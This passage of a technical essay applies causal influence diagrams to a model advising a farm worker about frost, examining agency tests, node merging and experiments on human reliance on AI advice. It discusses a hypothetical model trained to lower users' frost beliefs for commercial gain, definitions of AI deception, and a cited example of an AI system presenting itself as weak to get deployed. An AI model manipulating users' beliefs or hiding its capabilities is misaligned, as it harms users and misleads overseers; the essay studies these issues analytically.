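They add that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind another way of deriving the predicted clicks, one that wouldn't create an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of the predicted clicks. The labelled diagram is the same either way, which is why they warn about arrows into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes. They suggest that incentive analysis might be extended to mechanisms that depend on one another, but leave this for later work.

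Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, argues that the diagram draws the system's model of a person's opinion as an ordinary node when it is already a mechanism. He agrees that the disputed arrow depends on the prediction rule and would remove it if the rule were a fixed formula. His objection about the model has some force, since a rule learned from many interactions counts as a mechanism in the rest of the method. But the conclusion about incentives still holds, because his own diagram for a learned rule also links the predictions to how people react.

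The labelled diagram leaves out the fitting behind an automatic belief, as it does for the predicted clicks. The grower's M_B has been fitted to the model's past answers, just as the click rule has been fitted to past users.

### A model trained to produce a belief

Some developers may care more about what users believe than about what they do. Suppose a company asks the farm worker every evening how likely frost seems, and trains its model to lower that number because worried customers cancel their subscriptions. The worker trusts the model, believing frost has a probability of 0.79 after the answer "frost" and 0.05 after "no frost", and covers the crop whenever the belief is above 0.1. The model learns to answer "no frost" every night, so the belief is always 0.05, the worker never covers the crop, and the farm loses 3 a night.

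With B in the diagram and the training included, the test clearly identifies the answer as a decision and the belief as its goal. If the worker became suspicious and read "no frost" as a bad sign, training would switch the answer to "frost". It would do so even if the belief had no effect on the covers, but not if the answers had no effect on the belief. The arrow from M_B to M_A is therefore terminal.

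Without B, the experimenter has to look for a response to M_H, which now runs from the answer to the action. Suppose the experimenter wants to reverse it, so that the worker covers after "no frost" and not after "frost". There are two ways to do this:

- Swap the beliefs, so that the worker thinks frost 5% likely after "frost" and 79% likely after "no frost". The instructions stay the same. Training now makes the model answer "frost" every night.
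- Swap the instructions, so that the worker covers when the belief is below 0.1. The beliefs stay the same, and the model goes on answering "no frost".

The new rule from answer to action is the same in both cases, but M_A responds in only one. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is fully clear how to measure it and intervene on it, and they extend this advice to mechanisms. "Changing the user's mechanism" fails that standard here because it could mean changing the beliefs or the instructions. An experimenter who changed the beliefs would find a terminal edge from M_H to M_A and conclude that the model was trained to keep the crop uncovered. One who changed the instructions would find no edge and label the answer a chance node.

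The mistake gets worse when the user is a grower who adapts to the price. M_H then has an incoming terminal edge from M_U and may also appear to have an outgoing one to M_A. Algorithm 2 would label the grower's action as both a decision and a utility, which the definition of a causal game doesn't permit. It would also join the grower and the model into one agent, because a chain of terminal edges now connects them. The belief node, B, removes the overlap as long as beliefs are automatic. If the grower believes what is convenient, the double label moves to B. The modeller can then add a score node for the number the company records, so that the score is the model's utility and the belief is only a means to it.

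Leaving an immediate rating out of the diagram only hid the fact that the answer adapts. A diagram without the user's belief, B, can also assign the model the wrong goal, because the user's action depends on that belief and can be mistaken for it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention that can be used to check the difference. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be just as willing to take some other action if that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

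For the company's model, the relevant alternative is the answer "frost". If the worker's belief were certain to be 0.05 after either answer, "frost" would score just as well, so the model intends the belief. If somebody instead locked the covers in the shed, the crop would stay uncovered after either answer, but "frost" would still raise the belief and lower the score, so the uncovered crop is a side effect. For a model trained to keep the crop uncovered, the lock would make both answers equally good.

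### When the user sees through it

A labelled diagram can also overstate what the model can achieve. A worker who knows how the model answers, and reasons correctly, can't be kept at a belief of 0.05 every night. If the answer is always "no frost", it carries no information, so the belief stays at the frost rate of 0.3 and the worker always covers. The path test shows only that the answer leads to the belief, so anyone who treats the worker's beliefs as fixed will wrongly expect 0.05 every night.

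No other way of answering helps the company. With the accurate model, the average belief is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05, which is also 0.3 if the figures aren't rounded first. Whatever rule the model follows, a user who knows the rule and updates correctly has an average belief equal to the true frost rate. The company can lower the average only for users who don't know what the model has been trained to do.

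The causal test still labels the belief as the model's goal, since it holds M_B fixed while checking for a response in M_A. That label seems right because the training pushes towards lower beliefs. Whether it succeeds depends on M_A → M_B, one of the arrows missing from the labelled diagram. The diagram therefore hides people's defence against the model's influence, whereas the missing arrow in the recommender example hid an influence on people.

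### Beliefs inferred from behaviour

Published work on deception in causal games usually does not use a belief node. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines belief only in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement was false.

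They illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller does best to defend whether it is strong or weak, and the target attacks only after a retreat. So when a weak signaller defends, the target does not attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

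The definition has the advantage that nobody has to look inside the target's head. Applied to the frost example, though, it gives strange results:

| Situation | Probability of frost in the user's mind | What the user does | Belief by the behavioural definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 8, accuracy 0.9, answer "frost" | 0.79 | Leaves the crop uncovered | There will be no frost |
| Price 1, accuracy 0.6, answer "no frost" | 0.22 | Covers | There will be frost |

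In the top row, the user would cover the crop if certain of frost, because 8 is less than 10. The user leaves it uncovered and so counts as believing that there will be no frost, despite thinking frost 79% likely. Belief in this sense changes with the price of covers, so it can't be used to separate reliability from consequences.

It also can't serve as the value of B. Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. If believing in frost is partly defined as covering the crop, then "believes in frost" rules out "leaves the crop uncovered", and the experimenter can't set the belief and the action independently. A belief node needs a measure separate from the action, such as asking people what they believe. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did something similar by measuring the size and direction of belief changes.

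In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) argues for keeping the two apart. His diagram describes when it is worth reasoning about an opponent's mind. It has one node for whether a conflict has a calculable best strategy and another for whether the agent thinks it does. The final node is the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. He chose accuracy over behaviour because people often act against what they know, as when a player knows the best strategy in a game but plays something else out of emotion or habit.

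Whether the diagram has a separate node for the user's belief affects which definitions of deception can be applied. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision, and the target has a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. On a frosty night, the company's model leaves the worker with a false belief and an uncovered crop, but it doesn't deceive by this definition because it doesn't intend the worker's decision, as the locked shed shows. A definition based on whether the model intends the belief would count this as deception, but applying it requires a diagram that includes the belief.

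### Beliefs about the whole diagram

A user may also be wrong about the situation itself, for instance about what the developer trained the model to do. A single number for the chance of frost can't represent that error. Several formalisms therefore represent each belief as a separate diagram. Ward and colleagues do so for a single agent, whose intentions depend on its own causal model. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) links several such diagrams so that agents can hold conflicting beliefs about one another.

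*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives each player a private belief about which causal structure is true, and a belief about the other players' beliefs. But it assumes that players act independently, with no direct causal path from one player's decision to another's, so it doesn't cover an adviser whose answer the user reads before acting.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) has no such restriction. In its main example, a human can see how capable an AI system is and wants to know whether it reports this honestly. The system wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and would deploy only a weak system, so it always presents itself as weak. If it is highly capable, the human notices the lie and refuses to deploy it. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system imagines,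 and predicting it requires the diagrams of both games.

Their framework also allows for people who reason only a few steps ahead. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed. At depth 1, it allows that others may be choosing their policies, but assumes they reason at depth 0. Foxabbott and colleagues say that an agent with an assigned policy is modelled as a part of the environment that isn't an agent and can't adapt.

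This lets each user judge agency for themselves. A grower at depth 0 treats the company's model as an instrument that is right 90% of the time, so after reading "no frost" their belief in frost is 0.05 and they leave the crop uncovered. A grower at depth 1 expects the company to have trained the model on trusting customers, so they ignore the answer, their belief stays at 0.3, and they cover the crop. The two growers read the same answer and want the same thing, but they disagree about whether the answer is a chance node or a decision.

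## Which ways of merging nodes are legitimate?

The frost diagrams so far leave out the question that someone must ask before the model can answer. In most advisory systems, the user asks it. The grower types the question, reads the answer and then covers the crop or doesn't.

Suppose a modeller draws one node for the grower and one for the model. The grower's node then contains both the question and the action. The question shapes the model's answer and the answer shapes the action, so the two nodes form a loop. Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms but not between ordinary nodes, so their test can't start from this diagram.

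The loop appears only because the modeller has drawn a node for each party instead of each event. The question, the answer and the action happen in that order, and there are five ways to group them.

| Grouping | Loop? | What the diagram no longer separates |
|---|---|---|
| Question / answer / action | No | Nothing |
| Question and answer / action | No | The user's way of asking and the model's way of answering |
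| Question / answer and action | No | The model's way of answering and the user's way of acting |
| Question and action / answer | Yes | Not permitted |
| All three together | No | Everything the two parties do |

In the top row, the user is shown as a colour rather than a node. Suppose the grower can ask about frost in the valley or on the ridge. If the crop moved to the ridge, the grower would ask about the ridge, so the rule for asking adapts to the losses, as the rule for covering does. Algorithm 2 labels the question and the action as decisions and gives them the same colour. If the grower asks the same question every night, the question needs no node, which is why the earlier diagrams could omit it.

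If a modeller drops the model's answer from the diagram, nothing lies between the user's question and the user's action, so the modeller can merge them into one node. A diagram can therefore have a single node for the user only if it has no node for the model.

### The general condition

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a general version of this rule, in which a grouping is admissible if no path leads out of a group and back into it. The answer lies on a path from the question to the action, so a group with only the question and the action is not admissible. For the same reason, a node that combines the answer with the user's approval must also include any feeling of reassurance that lies between them.

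Xia and Bareinboim add that, in an admissible grouping, the groups can be put in an order with every arrow pointing forwards. Checking the order is safer, because a grouping can pass the condition about paths and still produce a loop. Suppose the grower asks the model in the morning to write a letter to an insurer. In the evening, an app automatically asks the model about frost, and the grower reads the answer. One arrow leads from the request to the letter and another from the frost answer to the covering. No path leaves and re-enters either the grower's pair of nodes (the request and the covering) or the model's pair (the letter and the frost answer). But if the modeller merges each pair into one node, the arrows form a loop from the grower to the model and back.

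Either merge would be fine alone, but together they create a loop between the grower and the model. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026), which reserves the word "coarsening" for groupings without loops, notes that combining two coarsenings can require a coarser grouping than one would expect. Here, the finest loop-free grouping that respects both merges puts the grower and the model in a single node. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) repairs any grouping that has loops by putting nodes in the same group exactly when each can reach the other along the arrows. This also leaves one node here. Before anyone has run an experiment, a modeller who insists on drawing each party as one node can therefore end up with a diagram in which the pair counts as at most one agent.

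A grouping without loops can still mislead. If the modeller merges only the letter and the frost answer, the merged diagram has a path from the request through the model to the covering and the losses, although asking for a letter doesn't affect the covers. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) warns about such new connections, because they can make an effect impossible to calculate from observations even when the original diagram allowed it. They also matter for agency, because Lemma 3 derives terminal edges from directed paths. An analyst who relied on it would expect the grower's requests for letters to adapt to frost losses.

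Two 2025 papers by Clément Yvernes, *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* and *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, extend the usual rules for calculating causal effects to diagrams with loops between groups, provided the underlying variables have no loop. A two-node diagram of the grower and the model might therefore be usable for predicting effects. But the rules don't label which nodes are decisions, and Kenton and colleagues' proofs assume that ordinary nodes form no loops.

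### Intervening before and after merging

A merged diagram should also predict the effects of interventions correctly. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare two ways to calculate an intervention's effect in coarse terms. One is to intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful if both give the same result.

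This requires a translation for interventions as well as for values. If the modeller may choose the two translations freely, the requirement can be nearly empty. Under an earlier definition, two completely unrelated models could each count as a version of the other, provided that the only permitted intervention was to do nothing and each model had only one possible background situation. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the translation of interventions from the translation of values:

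1. Take every detailed state that is compatible with the intervention.
2. Translate all of these states into coarse terms.
3. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the intervention translates into setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation.

In one of their examples, the modeller sorts 99 voters into three groups of 33 and represents each group by its total vote. Showing an advertisement has an obvious counterpart in the grouped model, but making the third voter vote yes doesn't, because it doesn't fix the total for that voter's group.

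In a strong abstraction, the two routes agree for every detailed intervention that has a translation, and every coarse intervention is the translation of some detailed one. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the modeller sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and may drop a leftover group. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful kind in practice.

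### Two merged frost diagrams

The table shows the results of applying the translation rule to both ways of merging the answer (A) and the action (H). It uses the frost example, with a price of 1 and a user who follows the answer.

| Intervention | Answer dropped | Answer and action in one node, J |
|---|---|---|
| Make frost certain | Same intervention; routes agree | Same intervention; routes agree |
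| Cover the crop, whatever the answer | Sets H; routes agree | No translation |
| Show "frost" and let the user react | Translates into doing nothing; routes disagree | No translation |
| Show "frost" but keep the crop uncovered | Sets H to "uncovered"; routes agree | Sets J to "frost" and "uncovered"; routes agree |

The third row describes the evening when somebody tampers with the user's phone. With the answer A dropped, every combination of weather, action and loss is compatible with the false message, so the rule translates the tampering into no intervention. The coarse diagram then gives a probability of 0.34 that the user covers, but the true probability is 1. Dropping A is therefore not a strong abstraction, so it is not a constructive one either.

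Beckers and Halpern give a physical example of the same fault. If a coarse model records only an object's kinetic and potential energy, changing the object's mass corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model, yet it changes both energies. They fix this by forbidding changes to the mass alone. The frost modeller can likewise drop the answer, provided nobody changes it without also setting the action.

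In the last row, someone changes the answer but not the action. This causes no trouble for either diagram, because the answer affects the losses only through the action.

The joint node J passes. Every intervention that has a translation gives the same result by both routes, and the experimenter can produce any value of J by setting the answer and the action together. But J passes partly because so many interventions have no translation. For example, J can't be used to work out what happens if a neighbour covers the crop, or if the message is false. A faithful merged diagram may therefore leave out exactly the interventions that would separate the user from the model.

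The modeller can also merge values. Xia and Bareinboim describe a nutrition study that replaces the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a dish with its calories, so dishes with different ingredients can have the same value. This is acceptable if a dish affects body weight only through its calories. For the frost losses, "frost" with a covered crop and "no frost" with a covered crop are also interchangeable. They are no longer interchangeable once a panel rates the answers, because the panel gives the two answers different numbers of stars.

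### When does a group count as an agent?

The abstraction so far concerns the values of variables, but the agency test depends on how mechanisms respond to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues extend faithful coarsening to mechanisms and use it to define a collective agent.

The definition of a single agent uses a rationality relation, which lists the policies that would be acceptable for someone with a given utility under each setting of the other mechanisms. A mechanism is an agent relative to that relation and utility if its actual policy is on the list for every setting. The relation used most often is best response, which accepts only policies with the highest expected utility while the other mechanisms stay fixed.

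Other relations are possible, including one that accepts policies within some distance of the best. Some human users who aren't best responders would satisfy it. For example, when covers cost 8.2, following the 90% accurate model costs 0.34 × 8.2 + 0.30 = 3.09 a night, while never covering costs 3. A grower who keeps following the model until the price passes 8.2 isn't a best responder, but the delay costs less than 0.1 a night. With a tolerance of 0.1, the grower's response to prices still counts as rational.

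To merge the nodes of a group, the modeller assigns each coarse node its own set of detailed nodes and specifies how values and mechanisms translate. The coarse diagram is a mechanised abstraction if it gives the same possible distributions of coarse values as the detailed one, both with no intervention and after every translatable intervention on mechanisms. Because a game can have several stable results, the comparison covers all of them. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the coarse mechanisms results from some detailed intervention. The modeller can then treat the group as one agent if a single coarse node represents it and that node's mechanism responds rationally to some utility. The node must also be non-trivial, meaning its behaviour changes under at least some settings of the other mechanisms.

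This definition shows why merging unresponsive mechanisms can't produce a responsive node. In a strong abstraction, any two coarse situations correspond to interventions that an experimenter could perform on the detailed system. If no mechanism in the group responds to either intervention, the group behaves the same way in both situations, given the same inputs. The coarse node then does too, as long as merging preserves the distinctions between those inputs. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help with AI debate, a safety proposal in which models argue against each other, because debate fails if the models secretly act as one. But the proposition requires every mechanism in the group to be unresponsive, and debaters that adapt to their judges would not meet that condition.

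### Why the actor and the critic pass

The actor-critic program, in which one part rates the options and the other picks the highest-rated, meets the definition. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that each leads to a good state, and let r₁ and r₀ be the chances of a reward in a good and a bad state. In Jørgensen and colleagues' equations, the critic's ratings are

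action 0: s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀

action 1: s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀,

and the actor takes action 1 unless its rating is lower. Substituting the ratings into the actor's rule removes the critic. What remains is a rule that depends only on the mechanisms of the state and the reward, and it is the best response of a single agent that wants the reward. In the greenhouse, both diagrams therefore predict the switch from oats to barley when the soil changes.

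The proof covers changes to the state, the reward and the action. Changes to the critic's rule have no equivalent in the coarse diagram, so the diagram doesn't describe their effects. This matters little when one developer runs both parts. It matters more for a farm whose employee earns a bonus by following a model's ratings, because replacing the model is one of the most likely changes and the coarse diagram can't represent it.

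The equations also give the critic correct ratings for both actions. A critic scored only on the action taken may rate the other action incorrectly. For example, the farm that never learns how well barley does on the new soil keeps planting oats. The abstraction fails there because a single agent seeking a good harvest would switch to barley.

### Countries as voters and as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also test how well a coarse agent can replace a large group. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. Citizen i of country c has the utility

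aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the pollution of all five countries together and a, b and d differ between citizens. Pollution at home brings some benefit at first, and global pollution harms everyone. The experimenters intervene by lowering a for individual citizens by up to 0.1, as a tax or a campaign might, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65.

In the detailed model, all the citizens are players, and the result is an equilibrium in which nobody gains by changing alone. In the coarse model, there are only five players. Each country has a utility of the same form, with its own A, B and D, and its equilibrium pollution is

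q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

The experimenters estimate δ for each country from runs that change citizens' preferences only in other countries. For one voting rule, they use an average of the citizens' values instead. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to convert the changes in citizens' preferences into a value of α for each country, and test the predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would result without intervention.

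| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (payments make honest reports worthwhile, and the country maximises total utility) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each country is provably an agent, because a sum of utilities of this form has the same form. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect learning.

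The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks, because any five pollution levels are an equilibrium of the coarse model if α = 2(q + δQ) for each country. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens and can use any of them to set each country's α. It could therefore fit any voting rule whose results are predictable enough from those changes, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A harder test would be to fix one country's pollution from outside and check whether the others move along the line q = α/2 − δQ while α stays the same.

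The random dictator's failure is also ambiguous. The network's inputs don't include who wins the draw, so it can't predict the result closely. But on each draw the country does behave like an agent, the citizen in charge.

Both problems arise from the freedom that Beckers and Halpern objected to. Jørgensen and colleagues require each coarse mechanism to have its own translation but otherwise leave the choice to the context, and here a flexible network determines the translation. When applying the method to a model and its user, it would be better to fix the translation before looking at the results.

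### When do a model and its user qualify?

The verdicts here come from applying Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions to the frost example, with best response as the standard and low losses as the utility. Jørgensen and colleagues don't themselves analyse an adviser and its user.

In the coarse diagram, an arrow from frost to the pair's action makes it look as if the pair sees the frost. Adding a node for the model's weather data, which are right 90% of the time, fixes this. The diagram becomes frost → data → covering → losses, with another arrow from frost to losses.

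| Pair | One agent that wants low losses? |
|---|---|
| Frozen model that reports the data, user who wants low losses | Yes |
| Model trained on losses, worker with a fixed protocol | Yes, if the system includes the training |
| Both adapt to the losses | Only if they can't settle on ignoring each other |
| Neither adapts | No |
| Model trained on ratings, user who wants low losses | No |

With the frozen model, the answer passes on everything in the data, so the user does what a single agent with the data would do, whatever the price or the frost rate. This would fail if the answer left something out. Suppose the data could indicate either a 20% or a 90% chance of frost, and the model answered "frost" in both cases. At a price of 5, a single agent would cover only in the second case, but the user couldn't tell the cases apart. Even when the pair qualifies as a single agent, its goal is the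 user's own.

With a fixed protocol, the model does the adapting, and the pair again makes the best use of the data.

When both adapt, they can get stuck with uninformative answers and a user who covers every night. A single agent with the data would never choose that result, so the pair and the single agent have different sets of possible results, and the abstraction fails. The bad result is stable only because every way of answering leads to the same losses once the user ignores the answers. If the developer breaks such ties in favour of reporting the data, the user has a reason to start listening again, so the bad result is no longer stable and the pair qualifies as one agent.

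The pair would also qualify if each party chose its policy assuming that the other would adjust. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality. It requires beliefs about which other nodes are agents and what they want, so a grower who regards the model as a fixed instrument can't reason this way.

In the last row, the pair loses 1 a night, whereas a single agent with the data would lose 0.64. Treating the joint node as one agent with two goals, as Algorithm 2 does, therefore fails the abstraction criterion. If the modeller removes the data node, the covering becomes the best response of an agent who can't see the weather, but that agent is just the user.

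All these verdicts come from comparing stable results. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their models don't naturally describe the learning that leads to an equilibrium, or learners that cycle without reaching one. If a grower trusts the model a little more or less each week while the developer keeps retraining it, the theory doesn't apply until both settle down.

### Merging one night with the next

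When a grower asks for advice repeatedly, tonight's question leads to an answer and then an action. If the action ruins the crop, that may change how the grower phrases tomorrow's question. If the modeller merges each of tonight's nodes with tomorrow's, the action influences the question, and the diagram has a loop again.

Kenton and colleagues avoid this in Appendix B of *Discovering Agents*, where a program plays a slot machine twice. They drop the first round's arm and reward and merge only the mechanisms of the two rounds, which may form loops. Algorithm 2 then labels the remaining arm as a decision and the remaining reward as its utility.

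Under their convention, an experimenter observes only the second round's version of a merged mechanism but sets both versions. The experimenter sets both because, if only the second round's rewards changed, the program would have no chance to learn about them before choosing. Observations leave out the first round because it includes choices that the program made before learning anything.

When the nights are merged, "the model becomes less accurate" must mean, for the grower, that it was already less accurate on the earlier nights from which the grower learns. The merged diagram can't represent a model that fails on only one night. A grower who never asks about the ridge also gathers no evidence about the model's accuracy there, and merging the nights leaves a single rule that doesn't show why this evidence is missing.

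### Choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms start from a given list of variables, and the paper's advice on choosing them rules out some tempting ways of drawing an adviser. Two of its requirements came up earlier with the belief node. It should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, and variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Each variable should also represent something that matters to the modeller, either as a way for an agent to influence the world or as something valuable in itself. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping.

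"The user" and "the model" are unsuitable as variables, whether or not the diagram has loops, because it isn't clear what values they could take. "The answer shown at 8 p.m." is suitable because it has a list of possible values and somebody could change it. "The user's trust" can be an ordinary node if it means a number that the user reports each evening. But if it means the user's general readiness to act on answers, it is part of the user's rule, or policy, and belongs among the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues found that drawing a policy as if it were an ordinary variable had caused confusion in earlier work.

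Logical independence requires a merged node to replace its parts. If the answer A stays in the diagram next to the merged node J, setting J to "frost" and "covered" rules out setting A to "no frost". A node for "the user followed the advice" also fails this requirement if the diagram includes the answer and the action, because those two determine its value.

Overlapping groups fail for this reason too. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100 by 100 grid of pixels, with one coarse variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so an experimenter can't set one count freely while holding the other fixed. Similarly, if a modeller draws one node for "the user" (question and action) and another for "the conversation" (question and answer), both nodes contain the question, so the modeller can't change either independently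 of the other.

Goals can also overlap. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent who wants more bicycles in the world and another who wants fewer. Two utility nodes would be related logically rather than causally, so they define a utility as a function of the nodes and leave it out of the diagram. The same problem arises for advice when a grower wants a small frost loss and a company that sells replacement plants has trained its model to make the loss large. If the diagram has one node for the loss, Algorithm 2 gives the grower and the model the same colour, although they want opposite things. Using two nodes corrects the colours, but the experimenter can't set the two utilities independently.

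## How could one find out which diagram fits a real model and its users?

Kenton and colleagues work through all their examples on paper, where they can stipulate how each mechanism responds. With a real model and real users, an experimenter has to measure the responses, which takes two experiments. To label the user's action, the experimenter freezes the model and changes what the action leads to. To label the answer, the experimenter fixes what users do with answers and changes what the answers lead to.

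Algorithm 1 draws an arrow whenever changing one mechanism makes any difference to another. In an experiment, two samples of human behaviour almost always differ a little by chance, so the experimenter has to choose how large a difference counts. With few participants, the experimenter can mistake a real decision for a chance node, and with very many, even a trivial response makes a node count as a decision. The size of the response is therefore worth reporting along with the label.

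### Changing what the user's action leads to

Suppose participants in an online experiment each look after a simulated crop and keep whatever money is left after their losses. The model is frozen, and its accuracy, the frost rate and the cost of frost on an uncovered crop are the same as before. Participants know all this, and the experimenter then announces one of four cost schemes.

| Announced cost | Cheapest rule for the user |
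|---|---|
| Covering costs 1 | Follow the answer |
| Covering costs 20 | Never cover |
| Every night costs 1, with or without covers or frost | All rules cost the same |
| Every night costs 20, with or without covers or frost | All rules cost the same |

The experimenter measures reliance, which is the chance of covering after "frost" minus the chance of covering after "no frost". It is 1 for a user who follows the model and 0 for a user who ignores it.

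If reliance falls when the price of covers rises from 1 to 20 but is the same under both flat charges, the response passes both checks, and the action is a decision with the losses as its utility. If reliance falls just as much when the flat charge rises, participants are reacting to the mention of a high cost and not to what covering does, so the edge isn't terminal. Real people's reliance will probably fall a lot when the price rises and a little when the flat charge does. Kenton and colleagues' definition strictly requires no response to the flat charge, but a practical experimenter would compare the two falls and accept a large enough difference.

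If reliance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The participants may be following a fixed protocol, but they may also have missed the announcement or thought the money too little to matter. A short quiz on the costs can check for inattention. The price of 20 makes the money matter more, because following the model then costs 7.10 a night, while never covering costs 3. Participants can see without arithmetic that never covering is cheaper, since a cover costs more than the frost does. At a price of 9, the difference is only 0.36 a night.

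A moderate change in the price would not help, because following the answer is the best rule at every price from about 0.5 to 7.9. A perfect decision-maker would therefore act the same way if the price rose from 1 to 5. Many studies vary the stakes without changing which action is best, so they can fail to detect a decision.

Averages can also hide differences between users. If reliance falls from 1 to 0.5, half the participants may have stopped covering while the other half obey a protocol, or everyone may now cover after every second warning. Averaging merges users with each other, much as a joint node merges a user with a model. Each participant should therefore play many nights at both prices, in random order.

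Outside the laboratory, growers also look at the sky, so a grower who covers the crop when the model predicts frost might have covered it anyway. To rule this out, the experimenter can reverse a few answers at random, with the growers' consent. Reversing one answer in twenty lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 86%, which doesn't change which rule is cheapest at a price of 1 or 20.

### Studies of people who take AI advice

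Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Across three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people took part, many with access to an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, at random. Participants consulted it on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Because the errors were random, this difference shows that the chatbot's answers changed people's answers, not just that the two tended to agree.

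Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny. But a reasoned policy of trust would produce the same pattern. If the chatbot is right on a share s of the questions, having it raises accuracy on average when the gain, 25s, exceeds the loss, 15(1 − s), which happens when s is above 37.5%. Someone who can't easily spot the errors does well to follow a chatbot that is right more often than that, and will be misled when it is wrong. Their finding that people grew more confident even after wrong answers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since a person with good reason to trust a source would also be more confident.

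Their third experiment comes closest to the frost design, because it added payments for correct answers and feedback after each question. These reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. The payments increased the reward for a correct answer without changing which answer was best to give, so even an ideal decision-maker would have had no reason to change answers, only to check them more carefully. The feedback also told people how reliable the chatbot was, so any fall in reliance could be a response to the payments (M_U) or to the chatbot's record (M_A). A clearer test would pay some participants for wrong answers. Those using the chatbot for a purpose would start avoiding its answers whenever they seemed right, while those who just copy would keep copying.

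*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. This suggests that much of the 75.6% has little to do with advice on serious problems. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

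Luettgau and colleagues also used language models to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. This could mean that they follow advice regardless of the consequences, but a user who thought the advice was good would also follow it at any stakes, as the grower does at any price between 0.5 and 7.9. The researchers didn't vary the stakes experimentally, which they say would be ethically very difficult. The trial also provides little evidence about advice that conflicts with the user's interests, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and on later review only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful.

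*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted badly justified advice, which is some evidence against the simplest protocol, "do what it says". The experiment doesn't show that following advice is a decision in the causal sense, because the experimenters changed the system's answer but not the consequences of following it. A person with a fixed habit of following well-argued advice would give the same results.

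### Does advice work through belief?

Asking participants how likely they think frost is, before they act, would show whether a belief node belongs in the diagram. If beliefs are automatic, the reported probability should change when the announced accuracy changes, while changing the price should affect only the action. Persuasion research has measured both action and something close to belief, though not always in the same people.

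*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who talked to an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. Three measured attitudes, as agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI systems moved agreement 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The fourth measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more on average after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional canvassers.

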